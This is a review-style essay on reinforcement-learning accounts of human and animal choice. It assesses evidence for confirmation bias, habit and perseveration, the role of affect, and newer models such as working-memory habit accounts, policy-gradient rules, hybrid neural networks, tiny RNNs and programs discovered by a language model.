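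People might also produce this ranking if they remembered partly what a symbol paid and partly how often they used to pick it. Complete feedback had made them pick the better symbol more consistently, so this habit would have been stronger with complete feedback. The scans don't rule this out. With complete feedback, the ventral striatum responded more to avoiding a loss than to suffering one, but an ordinary prediction error would also be higher after getting nothing than after a loss. The same objection applies to Klein's experiment, in which people preferred a symbol that had beaten its partner by a wide margin.

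### Learning more from outcomes that favour the choice

A learner can also distort outcomes by weighting some more than others. In 2017 Palminteri and colleagues used the delta rules for chosen and unchosen options to test whether people learn equally from good and bad news. Twenty people received partial feedback (the chosen option's outcome) and another twenty received complete feedback (both outcomes). Each person made 192 choices between symbols that won or lost a point. In one pair, both symbols won half the time. In two pairs, one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the last pair, the chances of winning were 83% and 17%, and they swapped halfway through.

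With partial feedback, people learned more from results that were better than expected. This could reflect a preference for good results in general, or for evidence that they chose well. Complete feedback separates the two explanations, because a good result for the unchosen option suggests that they chose badly. People learned more when the chosen symbol did better than expected and when the unchosen one did worse than expected. The researchers called this a confirmation bias.

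The best model had two learning rates, one for outcomes that favoured the choice and one for outcomes that counted against it. Its BIC was 155, compared with 162 for a model with four rates and 179 for a model with one. The researchers measured the bias as the difference between the two rates divided by their sum. It averaged 0.36 in the less biased half of the group and 0.72 in the more biased half. A bias of 0.36 means the rate for favourable outcomes is about twice the rate for unfavourable ones, and a bias of 0.72 means it is about six times as high.

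Suppose the learning rates are 0.3 and 0.1, and two options each pay 1 half the time and otherwise nothing. If someone keeps picking the same option, its learned value settles around 0.75 and the other's around 0.25, although both are worth 0.5. Consistent with this, the more biased half of participants favoured one of the two equal symbols more strongly than the less biased half did, and chose worse after the odds swapped.

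The researchers also took the two-rate model's success as a sign that a single system handles obtained and forgone outcomes. This inference is weak because two systems could easily have similar learning rates, and Boorman's scans found the two kinds of error in different parts of the brain.

### How an unbiased learner can look biased

Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, argues that the method can find this bias where there is none. His example is a learner that estimates an option's chance of paying by counting, as Bayes' rule prescribes if every chance was equally likely at the start:

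estimate = (wins + 1) / (outcomes seen + 2)

This is a delta rule with a learning rate of 1/(n + 3), where n is the number of outcomes already seen. The rate is one third for the first outcome, one quarter for the second, and so on. At each step, it is the same for good and bad news. But the standard analysis assumes that learning rates stay constant.

Suppose A has paid 12 times and B 7 times in 19 trials with complete feedback. The counting learner values A at 0.62 and B at 0.38, so it picks A on trial 20. This time A pays nothing and B pays 1.

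| Learner | A afterwards | B afterwards | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, rate now 1/22 | 0.59 | 0.41 | A |
| Fixed rate of 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.57 | B |
| Fixed rates: 0.3 for favourable outcomes, 0.05 for unfavourable | 0.59 | 0.41 | A |

The counting learner sticks with A, because one result barely changes its estimates after so many. An unbiased model with a fixed rate of 0.3 wrongly predicts a switch. Lowering that rate to 0.05 would correct the prediction for this trial but make the early predictions worse. If A gives a reward and B doesn't on the first trial, the counting learner puts A ahead by 0.33, but a learner with a rate of 0.05 puts it ahead by only 0.05. A model with two rates can learn quickly from early successes and still change little after later failures, so fitting it to the counting learner's choices wrongly indicates a confirmation bias.

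Godara simulated such learners, fitted the usual model to their choices, and recovered the same pattern of learning rates as in people. His mathematical analysis attributes this to how rarely both biased and counting learners switch options. A biased learner's values drift far apart, while a counting learner's values soon hardly change. People in the 2017 experiment also switched less than an unbiased learner with a fixed rate would.

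When Godara refitted the 2017 data with complete feedback, the counting model and the two-rate model nearly tied, with average BICs of 22.1 and 23.3 (lower is better). The scores imply that each fit covered only 24 choices, though every person had made 192. The two-rate model predicted the choices better (a log-likelihood of −6.9 against −9.5), but BIC penalizes its two extra parameters, and with so few choices the better fit could hardly make up for that penalty. Godara suggests that people may combine a falling learning rate with a smaller bias than the published one, but he doesn't conclude that they are Bayesian.

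Counting also can't fully explain choices in the pair whose odds swapped. After 12 trials under the old odds, a learner that weighs all outcomes equally would need about 12 more to rate the two options equally, and by then the pair's trials were over, so anyone who adapted sooner wasn't only counting.

Godara proposes a direct test. After training on two options that both pay half the time, people learn about a new option that pays, say, 60% of the time, and then choose between it and their favourite of the original two. A counting learner values the favourite at about 0.5 and should take the new option. A learner with the biased rates above values the favourite at 0.75 and might keep it. But if people learn about the new option by choosing it freely, the same bias would raise its value to about 0.82, and a biased learner would also take it. For the test to distinguish the two learners, people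 would have to learn about the new option in a way that the bias does not affect.

### Habit, and the case that the bias is real

Perseveration is the older rival explanation, since a habit of repeating choices can look like unequal learning rates. The 2017 comparison included a model with perseveration, but its habit depended only on the latest choice. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, let the habit build up over many choices. They ran a similar task online with 143 people for each type of feedback. The confirmation bias was clear when the model had no habit or only a one-choice habit, but it disappeared when the habit could build up gradually. In the 2017 data with complete feedback, allowing a gradual habit shrank the bias, but it stayed significant (P = 0.03).

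Researchers who had reported the bias replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which reanalysed nine experiments with 363 people. Accounting for a gradual habit of repeating choices made the bias smaller, but it remained in the pooled data and in most of the experiments.

That reply assumed that fitting a model with both tendencies would separate them. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, simulated people with a habit but no bias, fitted the combined model to their choices, and still found a bias. One cause was a common fitting method that pulls the estimate of habit toward zero. Without that method, the false bias was smaller, but it disappeared only with about 7,000 choices per person, and most experiments collect a few hundred. They therefore checked whether the bias in real data was larger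 than the false one. It was larger in only five of ten experiments, or four if they divided the bias by the overall learning rate. It was larger on both measures in the 2017 experiment with complete feedback and in the ten experiments pooled.

So habit alone probably doesn't explain the 2017 result, but a falling learning rate still might. This test doesn't rule that out because the simulated people all had fixed rates. Nor does the 2023 reply, which came before Godara's paper and doesn't address his argument.

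*Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments in which people showed the bias when they chose freely but not when the experimenter told them what to choose. They may have been defending their own decisions, but the false bias could also produce this pattern. It arises because the model has to account for people repeating their choices, and favouring an option they were told to pick would not help it do that. The finding would still be useful for Godara's test, because forced choices could teach people about the new option without inflating its value.

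If the bias is real, it could be useful. In simulations for *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre and Summerfield found that it can make decisions more accurate when outcomes are noisy, because chance results sway the learner less. Godara answers that such comparisons give the unbiased learner a constant learning rate. A rate that falls over time also protects against noise, and it lets the estimates approach the true values.

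### Does the feeling do anything?

None of these models contains an emotion. People do feel bad about missed payoffs, but the feeling might be a by-product of a calculation that would change their choices anyway. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, asked people to rate how pleasant or unpleasant they felt during three bandit tasks. ("Affective valence" is this pleasantness.)

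In the first two tasks, people saw the outcomes of both options. The researchers estimated how much of the pattern in the ratings came from the reward itself, from prediction errors, and from comparing the chosen option with the other.

| Task | People recruited | What they rated | Reward | Prediction error | Comparison with the other option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | Their general feeling at that moment | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
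| Second | 191 | How the choice or outcome made them feel | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

All three mattered in both tasks, but how much each mattered depended heavily on the task and the question. The comparison column also includes what people expected from each option when they chose. The part closest to regret, the obtained payoff minus the forgone one, accounted for 0.13 in the first task and only 0.02 in the second.

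Parr and colleagues then added a second running average to Q-learning, which tracked how each option had made the person feel instead of what it had paid. Both averages predicted choices, but past rewards predicted them three to four times as strongly. The feelings in this analysis were estimated from payoffs and expectations, so they might have predicted choices only because they captured something about the payoffs that the Q-values had missed.

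The third task, with 421 people, was meant to separate the effects of feelings and rewards. Before each choice, a box on the screen showed a gain or loss of $2. Half the time the person received the amount in the box. Otherwise they received the payoff of the picture they chose, which was never more than 5 cents either way. Although the box had nothing to do with the picture, people felt worse about a picture's payoff when the box had shown a $2 gain, and they were then less likely to choose that picture again. In this task, people's past feelings predicted their choices more strongly than their past rewards did.

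A learner without feelings could do the same. If the box holds $2, the trial is worth about $1 on average, so a payoff of 5 cents is 95 cents worse than expected. If the box holds a $2 loss, the same 5 cents is $1.05 better than expected. A learner that used this difference to update the picture's value would avoid pictures it had seen with a full box. This is the relative scoring of the 2015 experiment, with payoffs judged against the contents of the box. The feeling people have about the box is closer to disappointment than to regret, because chance decided whether they got it and no other choice would have changed that.

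People also returned more often to pictures that had made them feel better than the model predicted, which is a better sign that feelings matter. This unexplained part of the ratings was unrelated to what the pictures had paid. It might be emotion, or it might reflect an evaluation of the outcome that the model didn't capture correctly, for example because people's expectations differed from the estimated ones. Parr and colleagues reply that any evaluation that shapes how people feel is already part of the emotion. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the question impossible to answer with ratings and choices. An experiment to answer it would have to change the feeling without changing the payoffs or expectations, as Gu tried to do with reappraisal instructions.

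### When the forgone outcome stays hidden

People preferred a losing symbol to a winning one only after complete feedback, which is rare outside the laboratory, where few people find out how the other job or flat would have turned out. With partial feedback, they picked the two symbols about equally often, and the fitted averages for gain and loss pairs were 22 cents apart instead of 34. Barakchian, Vahabie and Nili Ahmadabadi (2022), in *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, note that showing both outcomes prompts people to compare them as they learn, and that it is unclear how far this happens when options only appear side by side. The fixed pairs probably contributed to the preference too. Someone who always sees an option with the same alternative can choose by learning how the two compare, without knowing what the option is worth, which is harder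 when the alternatives keep changing.

The preference for good news about the chosen option, if it is real, does not depend on seeing the other option's outcome, so it may be more common in daily life than effects that do. It would also be harder to correct when that outcome is hidden. If a person overrates their usual restaurant and never hears about the one next door, the only evidence against the habit is the occasional bad meal, which a biased learner gives little weight.

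Palminteri and colleagues cite studies in which complete feedback led to worse choices when some options paid well only rarely. In everyday life, the missed payoffs people see are also rarely a fair sample. Suppose an option pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. Someone who hears about every win but only one failure in five would hear of 10 wins and 18 failures in 100 tries, and would value the option at about 3.6. If their own choice reliably paid 2, they would regret it and switch to an option worth half as much. In an experiment that showed them every forgone outcome, the same learning rule would lead them to keep their original choice.

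## Models that predict choices without Q-learning

Almost every model of these choices gives each option a learned value, and researchers disagree about how outcomes change that value. Some now doubt that people use such values at all, and several have proposed simpler processes that could produce the same choices. Others have used neural networks to search for the rule that best predicts the choices, then compared that rule with Q-learning.

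### Mistakes that people repeat

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, people learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each picture in a set of two to six. Each picture appeared 10 to 15 times, and the feedback was always truthful.

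The size of the set matters because working memory, which keeps a few things in mind for a short time, can hold the answers for two pictures but not reliably for six. A delta rule has no such limit, since it stores a separate value for every picture and key. People learned small sets almost at once and large ones gradually. The usual explanation was that they used working memory for small sets and relied more on a slow delta rule as the sets grew.

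Collins tested this explanation by looking at people's mistakes. Each picture had two wrong keys, so for every mistake she could count how often the person had already pressed that key and how often they had pressed the other wrong one. Someone who learns from negative feedback should avoid the mistake they have made more often, and with small sets, people did. This tendency disappeared with sets of six pictures in four of the five datasets that included them. In two datasets, when people made late mistakes with large sets, they more often pressed the wrong key they had already pressed more. Random key presses can't explain why the tendency disappeared, because enough of them to hide it would also have made people much less accurate.

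Models that combined working memory with a delta rule could not reproduce this pattern, even if the delta rule learned nothing from errors. Working memory still has some influence with six pictures and helps people avoid their past mistakes, so something else must have made them more likely to repeat those mistakes.

The best model replaced the delta rule with a habit that ignores outcomes. Each press, right or wrong, moves the link between that picture and that key a fraction α of the way toward its full strength of 1. The rule has the same form as the one for the dopamine signals that reinforce repetition in mice. If every key starts at 1/3, α is 0.1, and the person presses a wrong key, a delta rule lowers that key's value to 0.30, while the habit raises its strength to 0.40. Collins fixed β at 25 in these models. With that setting, the probability of choosing the same wrong key the next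 time the picture appears would be 18% under the delta rule alone and 73% under the habit alone.

The model with the habit had seven parameters, no more than some of its rivals, and gave the best fit in all six datasets. Collins also tried changing the delta-rule model by letting its values fade, adding a preference for certain keys, and switching working memory off when a set exceeded its capacity, but none of these changes made it reproduce the mistakes.

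### How a forgetful memory trains a blind habit

Neither working memory nor habit could learn a large set alone, because working memory forgets the answers and habit strengthens whichever key the person presses. Collins simulated the two together in a two-option bandit task, where memory held only the latest result from each option. Habit alone stayed at chance, however much better one option was. When memory had half the influence over choices, habit developed a preference for the better option, much as a delta rule would.

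For example, suppose both links start at 0.5 and α is 0.1. With some help from memory, the learner picks the better option on 14 of the first 20 trials and the worse one on 6. The links are then 0.89 and 0.73. With β at 5, the habit would now produce the better choice 68% of the time, even though its calculations never include reward. The habit can continue to favor the better option after the learner has forgotten the details.

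The same combination would be very hard to detect in most bandit tasks. With two options, only one mistake is possible, so a researcher can't test which mistake people repeat. SensorimotorAI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), a summary of a talk by Collins, describes the combination as "mimicking RL without computing values".

This habit rule never weakens a link, however, so a learner who kept choosing both options would eventually bring both links close to 1, and the preference would fade. The combination of memory and habit works best if memory finds the right answer quickly and the person then sticks to it, as people can when feedback is truthful.

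Feedback was less reliable in the seventh dataset, where 34 people learned sets of three or six pictures and the right key brought positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time. The best-fitting model again combined a memory process that depended on outcomes with a habit process that did not. But this time the memory process could average over several results instead of keeping only the last one, which makes it a delta rule with forgetting and limited capacity. The result is therefore better evidence that reward learning involves forgetting than that it isn't gradual.

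Collins also fitted a model with all three processes (working memory, habit and delta rule). It reproduced the pattern of mistakes too, but its extra parameters did not improve the fit enough to justify them. Value learning may therefore still make a small contribution, even in the truthful version of the task.

### Habits without values

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits don't depend on value. In their theory, one system works out which actions have good consequences, and a second makes the animal more likely to repeat whatever it has done before. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) reports that they tested the idea in a computer simulation, not on people or animals.

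In a classic experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unpleasant, for instance by pairing it with illness. A rat with little training then presses less, but one with a great deal of training often keeps pressing. According to Miller and his colleagues' theory, the heavily trained rat keeps pressing because it has pressed so many times before. The standard explanation is that the lever still has a high stored value, because the rat has not yet pressed it and received the spoiled food.

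The two explanations differ on how to break a habit. If habits depend on stored values, an animal or person should be able to break one just by learning that the action now leads to a poor outcome. They would also have to repeat a different action often enough to build a competing habit if habits depend on repetition.

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested the role of repetition in a registered report, a study whose plan reviewers approve before the researchers collect data. They varied how often people made a response independently of its value. Responses that people had made more often during training became stronger habits. This form of habit was only weakly related to the value-based measures of habit that other researchers use. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes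 a similar effect for sequences of actions. As people repeated a sequence, their goals had less influence on whether they chose it again.

These experiments are strong evidence that people have a habit process that ignores value, but they don't rule out a second slow learning process that uses value.

### Learning a policy directly

Another group of theories keeps reward but drops action values. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose that animals adjust their policy directly. Computer scientists call such rules policy-gradient methods. A simple one gives each option a preference p, which softmax (with β set to 1) turns into a probability P. After a reward r, the learner makes these changes:

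Chosen option: p ← p + η r (1 − P)

Every other option: p ← p − η r P

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose A pays 10 and B pays 4, the learner currently takes A 80% of the time, and η is 0.01. Taking A increases A's lead over B by 0.04, and taking B reduces it by 0.064 because B also pays. But the learner takes A four times as often, so the lead grows by 0.019 per trial on average. The learner comes to favour A without storing what either option pays.

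This rule is erratic because it strengthens B every time B gives any reward, however small. The usual fix is to subtract the average reward, here 8.8, before updating.

| Reward used in the update | Change in A's lead after taking A | After taking B | Average per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | +0.040 | −0.064 | +0.019 |
| Reward minus 8.8 | +0.005 | +0.077 | +0.019 |

The average effect is the same, but every trial now moves the learner toward A. However, the learner has to keep an estimate of the average reward. That estimate is a value, so the rule is now a form of actor-critic.

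*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) argues that policy-gradient methods need values to learn, though not to choose, so switching to them doesn't remove value from a model of behaviour. This objection is strongest when rewards are delayed, because the r in the rule must then stand for all the reward still to come, and the learner has to wait for it or estimate it. In a bandit task, the learner can use the raw reward without an estimate, though this makes learning noisier.

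In 2021 Ben Hayden, who had recorded the monkeys' responses to missed juice, and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not compute values by default. Economists treat value as a common currency. A person choosing between an apple now and a cake later would convert taste, effort and delay into amounts on a single scale and take the larger total. Many neurons fire more when an animal faces something it values, which researchers had taken as evidence that the brain computes such totals. But this activity may reflect something else that rises with value, and people can often choose by simple rules, such as comparing options on one feature. Hayden and Niv suggested that animals learn policies directly instead.

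The argument fits some of the evidence from animals. Hollon's rats often chose the single food pellet even though the cue for four pellets evoked a larger dopamine response, so dopamine did not reflect a total value that included effort. In Shin's rats, most striatal neurons that tracked an action value also tracked a sum or difference of values. But it is hard to prove that the brain has no common currency, since experimenters may have looked in the wrong place or in the wrong way.

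### Replacing Q-learning one part at a time

All these theories start from an idea about the mind. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) instead started from a large set of choices and asked which assumption of Q-learning kept it from predicting them. In their task, 862 people chose repeatedly among four options, for a total of 617,871 trials. Each option paid between 1 and 100 points, and the payoffs drifted independently.

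The researchers first looked for the best conventional model and found a Q-learner with six parameters. Its value for an option decayed when people didn't choose that option, and it tended to repeat or avoid the latest choice. The most flexible model was a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers from trial to trial and can learn almost any way of updating them. The researchers also built models of intermediate flexibility by replacing parts of the Q-learner with small neural networks. They trained all the models on data from 80% of the people and tested them on others. Random guessing would predict 25% of choices correctly.

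| Model | What it could use to update a value | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best Q-learner | Latest reward and the option's old value, in a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| First hybrid | The same two numbers, in any formula | 60.8% |
| Second hybrid | The latest reward and the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Third hybrid | The latest reward and a richer memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Everything, in any combination | 68.3% |

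The small difference between the top two rows was not statistically significant. The first hybrid could use any formula, and it learned one very close to the delta rule. So the delta rule is about as good as any rule can be if the learner remembers only one number for each option and updates it from the latest reward. But one number per option is not enough to predict choices well.

The third hybrid closed the gap completely. It keeps the values that drive choice separate from a memory that affects choice only by changing how the model responds to the next reward. Some parts of this memory track the last few rewards, and others track the whole session. The model does not use an option's old value to calculate the new one, and it computes no prediction error. Instead, it turns a reward of 70 points into a high or a moderate value, depending on how rewarding the session has been so far.

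People were more likely to repeat an option whose payoff had risen than one whose payoff had fallen, as if they expected the rise to continue. A Q-learner can favor the option whose payoff fell. Suppose one option pays 50 and then 70, and another pays 90 and then 70. If both start with a value of 50 and α is 0.5, the first ends at 60 and the second at 70, so the Q-learner is more likely to repeat the second. People also tried all four options in turn more often than the Q-learner-like model did in simulations.

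Eckstein and colleagues fitted a single version of each model to everybody. A network with a rich memory can use a person's early choices to adapt its predictions to that kind of player, which a Q-learner with one shared learning rate can't do. They report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation for their main results, though they accept that it may have contributed. They also paid people by the hour regardless of score, and points may have engaged the brain's reward system less than money or juice would.

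*Predictive and Interpretable* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, used a similar task and reached a milder conclusion. It described the learning rule that a network found as "strikingly similar" to the classic one. It too found that memory and a process that ignores reward improved predictions. The simplest Q-learner in that study had a fitted learning rate of 0.77, which means that more than three-quarters of an option's value came from its latest payoff. The model was therefore already close to one that stores only the latest payoff.

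### Networks with one to four units

Large networks predict well but are hard to understand. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) asked how small a network could be and still predict choices better than the established models. Each unit in their networks holds one number that changes from trial to trial, as a Q-value does, so a network with two units can be compared directly with a Q-learner that has two options.

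The networks were tested on eight datasets from six tasks. They were compared with more than 30 established models on the animal data, including Q-learning, planning and Bayesian models, and with more than ten on the human data.

| Task | Subjects | Units needed for the best predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Two options whose chances of reward swap | 2 monkeys, 10 mice | 2 |
| Simplified two-step task | 4 rats, 10 mice | 2 |
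| Two-step task in which the transitions also swap | 17 mice | 4 |
| Three options whose chances of reward change | 1,010 people | 5 to 20 |
| Four options with drifting payoffs | 918 people | 5 to 20 |
| Original two-step task | 1,961 people | 5 to 20 |

In every animal dataset, a network beat all the established models that had the same number of changing variables. In people, networks with only two to four units also beat established models with the same number of variables, though larger networks did better still. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 fixed parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for the established models, but Ji-An and colleagues tested every model on choices left out of the fit. They describe some of the gains as "numerically modest".

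Because the networks are small, the researchers could plot how each outcome changed a monkey's preference. A one-unit network fitted to one monkey behaved more like Q-learning than like a Bayesian learner, which partly supports reinforcement learning. An unexpected reward changed the preference a lot. Unrewarded choices moved the monkey toward indifference, whereas a Bayesian learner that knew the odds would have treated a failure on one side as evidence for the other.

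In the two-unit network, the value of an unrewarded choice also drifted toward the value of the other option instead of toward zero, a feature no established model had. If the chosen option had a value of 0.8 and the other 0.5, a failure would move the first value toward 0.5 but no lower. When the researchers added this drift to an ordinary Q-learning model, it predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

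### Values that people overwrite

In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and revise short computer programs that predict choices. They kept the programs that fitted best, then had the language model simplify them. They measured fit as the average probability that a program gave to the choices a subject made. For each dataset, the table shows how much the best programs improved on the best model built by experts.

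| Dataset | Improvement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People, four options | 5.8 |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 |
| Flies, two odours | 0.51 |
| Rats, two options | 0.50 |
| Monkeys, three pictures | 0.47 |

The older models failed by a large margin only on the human data. The task may be part of the reason, since people had four options and a hundred possible reward amounts, which leaves more to predict than two options that either give a reward or don't. But the programs also updated values differently. Those for flies kept an error-driven update with a varying learning rate. In the human programs, the researchers could replace that update for the chosen option by overwriting its old value with the latest reward.

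Overwriting is the delta rule with a learning rate of 1:

V + 1 × (r − V) = r

The old value cancels out. A learner of this kind doesn't need a prediction error, because it can just store the reward.

The values of the options people did not choose drifted toward a recent average of all rewards. Suppose an option pays 90 and then 50. Its value is now 50, and the only lasting effect of the 90 is a higher average, toward which the other options' values drift. An older reward should therefore make people *less* likely to repeat the choice that earned it. The researchers reexamined the data and found that the latest reward did make people more likely to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards made them more likely to switch. Standard Q-learning predicts that all of these rewards make repetition more likely.

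The study shares several researchers with Eckstein's, and its human task has the same design, so the two are not independent evidence for a richer memory. Collins's task is quite different, but its results also suggest a fast memory for recent outcomes alongside a process that repeats past choices.

Monkeys like to try new pictures. Earlier models explained this by adding a bonus to each new picture's expected reward, so the bonus and the expected reward shared one scale and changed at one rate. Those models underestimated how strongly the monkeys preferred new pictures at first. Most of the new monkey programs did better by keeping novelty and reward as separate quantities, as one would expect if Hayden and Niv are right that the brain doesn't convert everything into a common currency before choosing.

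### Which assumptions the results contradict

None of these studies tests Q-learning against SARSA. The two rules are identical in the one-step tasks, so the failures there apply to both. The two-step datasets could in principle distinguish the rules, but the researchers did not use them for that. In the rats' two-step task, Kasenberg and colleagues could usually remove the model-free values from their programs with little or no loss, which counts against both rules.

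The policy-gradient theories explain choice without action values, so they conflict with Q-learning and SARSA in particular. They are compatible with actor-critic models and with the idea that dopamine carries a prediction error.

Actor-critic models have more trouble explaining repeated mistakes. In Collins's task, an actor-critic should also become less likely to press a key that has just proved wrong, or at worst leave its preference unchanged. People's slow learning process apparently made them more likely to press it again. The overwritten values in the four-option task are a problem for any model that learns gradually, whether it stores values or preferences. Both findings challenge incremental learning from reward in general, at least as an account of behavior in short experiments.

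The drift that Ji-An and colleagues found in a monkey does not. A Q-learner needs one extra term to account for it.

### What better predictions leave unexplained

One argument for Q-learning is that it captures much of the behaviour. In Eckstein's data, a Q-learning model with six parameters predicts 60.6% of choices, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.3% for the best network. The model therefore achieves about four-fifths of the best network's improvement over guessing. Not all of this is due to learned values, because the model also has a term for repetition.

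Simple models also need less data than neural networks. In one mouse task, small networks needed about 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the established models. Training a larger network on all the mice first, then using it to guide the small networks, reduced this to 350. Many human experiments collect fewer trials than that, and a researcher with 40 volunteers has no larger group on which to train the larger network.

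Q-learning also predicts how behaviour should change in tasks nobody has run yet, once a researcher specifies the situations, actions and rewards. A network trained on people's choices among four options with drifting rewards has no obvious way to predict what the same people would do in a maze. But simplicity alone is a weaker argument for Q-learning than it used to be. The simplest of Kasenberg's programs were easier to understand than the experts' models, by a standard measure of code complexity, and nearly all the programs still predicted choices better than those models did.

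Psychiatrists and developmental psychologists use the parameters of a Q-learner to compare groups because the parameters are easy to interpret. But that helps only if the model is roughly right. Collins warns that a fitted learning rate may partly measure working memory. If patients with schizophrenia have a lower fitted rate than healthy people, they may still learn from reward normally but forget sooner.

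The strongest part of the defence is the link to the brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that dopamine changes the connections between the cortex and the striatum, in a network that approximates a reinforcement learning algorithm. A model that only predicts choices doesn't explain why dopamine neurons burst at a cue and dip when expected juice doesn't arrive. Collins suggests several ways to reconcile this evidence with her results. The striatum may learn values that have little influence on choices in such short tasks. Or it may support a more deliberate kind of learning than researchers have assumed, while the habit forms in connections within the cortex.

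Collins's task may also favour working memory. People learn at most six pictures in a few minutes, and they know that the right answers won't change. A rat that visits the same feeders for weeks, or a person who slowly comes to prefer one café, can't rely on working memory as much. Collins doubts that people switch reward learning off when they don't need it, since researchers usually consider it automatic.

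Some findings from other tasks do look like gradual reward learning. People who knew that only an option's colour mattered were still more likely to choose the same side of the screen again after a reward than after no reward. A habit of repeating choices regardless of their outcome can't produce that difference, and people had no reason to recall which side had been rewarded when they knew it was irrelevant. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) reports evidence from a variant of the two-step task that people both use model-free learning and plan with whole sequences of actions.

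A model that predicts choices better may still not describe how the brain makes them. Kasenberg and colleagues say that their programs are candidate hypotheses and are not guaranteed to match what the brain does. Two very different mechanisms can make the same choices, and in a bandit task the delta rule and the habit trained by memory nearly do. The useful test is an experiment in which the two mechanisms should make different choices.

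One such experiment would separate how often people make a choice from how likely it is to be rewarded. Suppose the experimenter tells people to press one key 30 times, with a reward on 20% of presses, and another key 10 times, with a reward on 80%. The next day, when working memory can no longer help, people choose freely between the keys without feedback. They should favour the first key if they choose by a habit that ignores outcomes, and the second if they choose by learned value. People might also remember the odds as facts, so the experimenter would need to train them on many pairs of keys and ask afterwards what they recalled.
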